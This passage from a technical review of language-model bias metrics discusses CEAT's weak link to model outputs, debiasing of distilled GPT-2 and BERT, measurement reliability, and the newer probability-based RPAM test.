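A lower CEAT score does not necessarily mean that a model is less biased. Training RoBERTa on the original, unbalanced biographies, with no attempt at debiasing, reduced its score from 0.49 to 0.22, a far larger drop than any of the debiasing methods produced. RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.12 in the three runs out of ten that were significant.

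### Distilled models and generated text

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and can pass on the larger model's biases. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* tries to prevent this in GPT-2 and its smaller version, DistilGPT-2, in two ways. One adds training sentences with the genders swapped. The other changes the predictions that the small model imitates, by combining the larger model's predictions for a sentence that begins "She works as a" with its predictions for the same sentence beginning with "He".

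To measure fairness, the researchers had each model continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions and counted how many continuations were about men and how many were about women. Dividing the smaller count by the larger gives a ratio in which 1 means equal treatment. Sixty continuations about men and forty about women would give 0.67. The table compares this ratio, averaged over 18 types of profession, with three CEAT scores:

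| Model | Fairness of text | Career/family | Math/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2, swapped sentences | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, both changes | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DistilGPT-2, ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| DistilGPT-2, swapped sentences | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| DistilGPT-2, both changes | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

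The DistilGPT-2 with both changes wrote about men and women almost equally often, yet it scored higher on all three tests than the ordinary version. Across the nine models in the study, the career/family score had almost no correlation with the fairness of the text (0.10). The average size of the three scores correlated with fairness at 0.79, so models with fairer text tended to have *larger* CEAT scores. Nine closely related models aren't enough to establish a general rule, but these results don't support using CEAT to predict this kind of output.

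Anisotropy may be part of the reason. If it hides associations in GPT-2, further training could rearrange the vectors and make an existing association visible. The jump from −0.04 to 0.75 on science/arts would then come from better measurement. Nobody has tested this, though running the whitened version of CEAT on the nine models would be a simple test.

The study also found that fairness in one kind of output did not carry over to another. When the researchers used the same nine models to predict occupations from biographies, the average gap in accuracy between men and women ranged from 0.098 to 0.109 across the models. Even the models that generated text with nearly equal numbers of men and women made predictions as unequal as before.

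### What a weak correlation can mean

This last result means that a model's behaviour has no single level of bias for CEAT to predict. If the fairness of generated text doesn't predict the fairness of a classifier, no intrinsic score could predict both. For a useful test, researchers have to name the behaviour first, then choose words and sentences to match it. The career/family list has no obvious connection with whether a classifier flags comments about Muslims, and only a loose one with whether a model can tell that a biography describes a surgeon.

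The output measures are also unreliable. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five sentence openings about Islam 100 times each. A classifier labelled 4.6% of the continuations as negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the text is. They also found that some of the openings about religion were themselves toxic or stereotyped, and removing these raised the correlation between CEAT and sentiment for religion from −0.42 to 0.11.

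Unreliable measurements put a ceiling on any correlation. A standard formula from psychology is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. Suppose that internal and output bias have a true correlation of 0.8, and that their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.47. A study of 12 models would usually find that this correlation is not statistically significant.

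Mismatches and noise only partly defend CEAT, because they could excuse a weak correlation for any measure, including a worthless one. Anyone who relies on this explanation should be able to show that the correlation improves when the mismatch is removed, as it did to some extent with the toxic word lists. The RoBERTa study is evidence against the explanation, at least for coreference, because a different measure of the same vectors tracked the outputs closely. The faults in the effect size also matter most in the comparisons these studies make, because context noise and anisotropy differ between models and can change with further training. CEAT scores can therefore vary for reasons unrelated to bias.

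A fairer test would compare versions of one model, take the sentences from the task and choose the words to match the outcome. For hiring, the tester could use real applications as the sentence pool, compare how strongly the model associates different names with words such as "competent" and "unreliable", and record which applicants it recommends. None of these studies did all of this. They also used models that are small by current standards (the largest was a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters), so their results may not hold for the chat models in use now.

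### CEAT as evidence that debiasing worked

Researchers nevertheless use CEAT to judge whether a debiasing method has worked. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that does not need a separate list of stereotypes for every group. They relied on a psychological theory that people judge groups by warmth and competence, and tend to see disadvantaged groups as cold, incompetent or both.

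Researchers ran CEAT on BERT with the original sentences and pooling, but replaced the attribute words with words for either warmth and coldness or competence and incompetence. When they compared European American with African American names, both pairs of lists gave medium effect sizes, between 0.5 and 0.8, while the usual pleasant and unpleasant words gave a small effect. When they compared European American men with Mexican American women, the effect was medium for competence, small for warmth and very small for pleasantness. A tester who used only the pleasantness lists could have concluded that BERT had little bias against these women.

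The debiasing step continued BERT's training on Reddit sentences with the following objective:

loss = 0.2 × (sum of squared products between name vectors and attribute vectors) + 0.8 × (distance from the original vectors)

The first part pushes each name's vector toward a right angle with the words for warmth and competence, to remove its association with them. The second part keeps the vectors close to their original values so that BERT keeps its other abilities. Ungless and colleagues report that the CEAT scores fell and that BERT's performance on ordinary language tasks did not decline.

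The researchers took sensible precautions against a false success. The names in the debiasing step did not appear in the CEAT tests, and the sentences came from 2018 instead of 2014. They also tested BERT with pleasantness words and group-specific stereotypes that were not used in the training. A lower score on those lists is better evidence than a lower score on warmth, because it suggests that the change extended to words outside the training objective.

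Even so, the training objective and the test measure nearly the same thing. If every name were at a right angle to every attribute word, all the cosines would be zero and CEAT would find no association. (Smaller cosines did not guarantee a lower score, since halving every cosine would leave the effect size unchanged.) CEAT was also the paper's only test for bias, as the ordinary language tasks measure ability. This matters because RoBERTa's score dropped sharply after training that made nothing fairer. To show that the debiased BERT treats people differently, one would have to use it for a task such as screening applications and compare the decisions.

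### A newer test based on word probabilities

Caliskan and two colleagues have since proposed a test that avoids cosine similarity altogether. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, describe the Relative Probability Association Metric, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. It works as follows:

1. Insert a target word, such as "man", into a prompt that says two words are associated, and stop just before the second word.
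2. Record the model's raw score for each attribute word as the next word.
3. Convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the attribute words alone.
4. Subtract the average probability of one attribute set from that of the other, which gives the target word's association score.
5. Calculate the effect size from the association scores with the usual WEAT formula.

For the third step, let z(v, t) be the raw score of attribute word v after target word t. The probability is

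p(v, t) = e^z(v, t) / Σ e^z(u, t)

where the sum runs over all the attribute words u in the test. Suppose that after "man" the raw scores are 2 for "math", 1 for "algebra", 1 for "poetry" and 0 for "art". The probabilities are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, and the association score is 0.365 − 0.135 = 0.23. If another target word raised all four raw scores by 5, the probabilities would stay the same, so a word that makes every attribute more likely gains no advantage.

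This conversion was essential. On GPT-2, the method's pleasantness scores for 399 words correlated with human ratings at 0.79 and 0.85, depending on the prompt. Without the conversion, the correlations were −0.37 and 0.02.

RPAM uses two fixed prompts, one for single words and one for phrases and sentences, rather than pooling over contexts, so it is closer to the template tests than to CEAT. It gives no distribution of effect sizes and can't show whether an association appears in some sentences and reverses in others. Because it keeps the WEAT formula, its effect size is still capped at 2 and insensitive to absolute differences.

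Its main selling point is what Hodel and colleagues call high predictive validity. They compared RPAM's scores with the outputs of three models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model from 2023, rated the pleasantness of words from one to five. Mistral-7B, the version without chat training, and a GPT-2 trained for the purpose labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The first row below gives rank correlations, and the other two give F1 scores, an accuracy measure on which guessing would score 0.5:

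| Model and task | RPAM and the model's output | Human ratings and the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 398 words | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, 804 sentences | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Trained GPT-2, 856 sentences | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These relationships are strong, but they concern words and reviews whose meaning is mostly uncontroversial. As the right-hand column shows, existing human ratings predicted the output of both Mistral models better than RPAM did, without any measurement of the model. A test for social bias is useful when it reveals something that isn't already known, such as whether a model rates the same application lower under a different name. None of the three tasks compared social groups.

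The results also don't overturn those of Cao and colleagues, who examined which of several models would treat groups most unequally. RPAM instead predicted which words a given model would label pleasant. A measure could predict these labels well within each model but compare models badly, for instance if its scores were larger in some models for technical reasons.

Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with CEAT only on the ten original WEAT tests in GPT-2. RPAM's scores were positive, meaning the association ran in the human direction, on all ten tests, while most of CEAT's published scores for GPT-2 are negative. The comparison favours RPAM in two ways. The researchers chose the wording of their prompts partly by how well it worked on these tests in GPT-2. They also counted every positive score as correct, so a faulty method that always gave positive scores would pass all ten tests. However,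 RPAM's scores were also positive on all ten tests in both Mistral models, which the researchers did not use to choose the prompts.

Hodel and colleagues suggest that RPAM does better because it compares the attribute words with one another. The correlations collapsed without the conversion, which supports their explanation. Using probabilities was not enough by itself, but it may also help, since a model generates text from them. Cao and colleagues gave a similar reason for why an older probability-based test did better than CEAT in their study. But Husse and Spitz found that older test unstable. Its score for flowers and insects in BERT fell from 0.41 to 0.09 when they used the full word lists instead of simplified ones.

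Nobody has compared RPAM and CEAT on the same outputs, so it is unknown whether RPAM predicts outputs better. Mistral-7B-Instruct's weights are public, so a researcher could run CEAT on the 398 words and compare the CEAT scores with the ratings the model gave.
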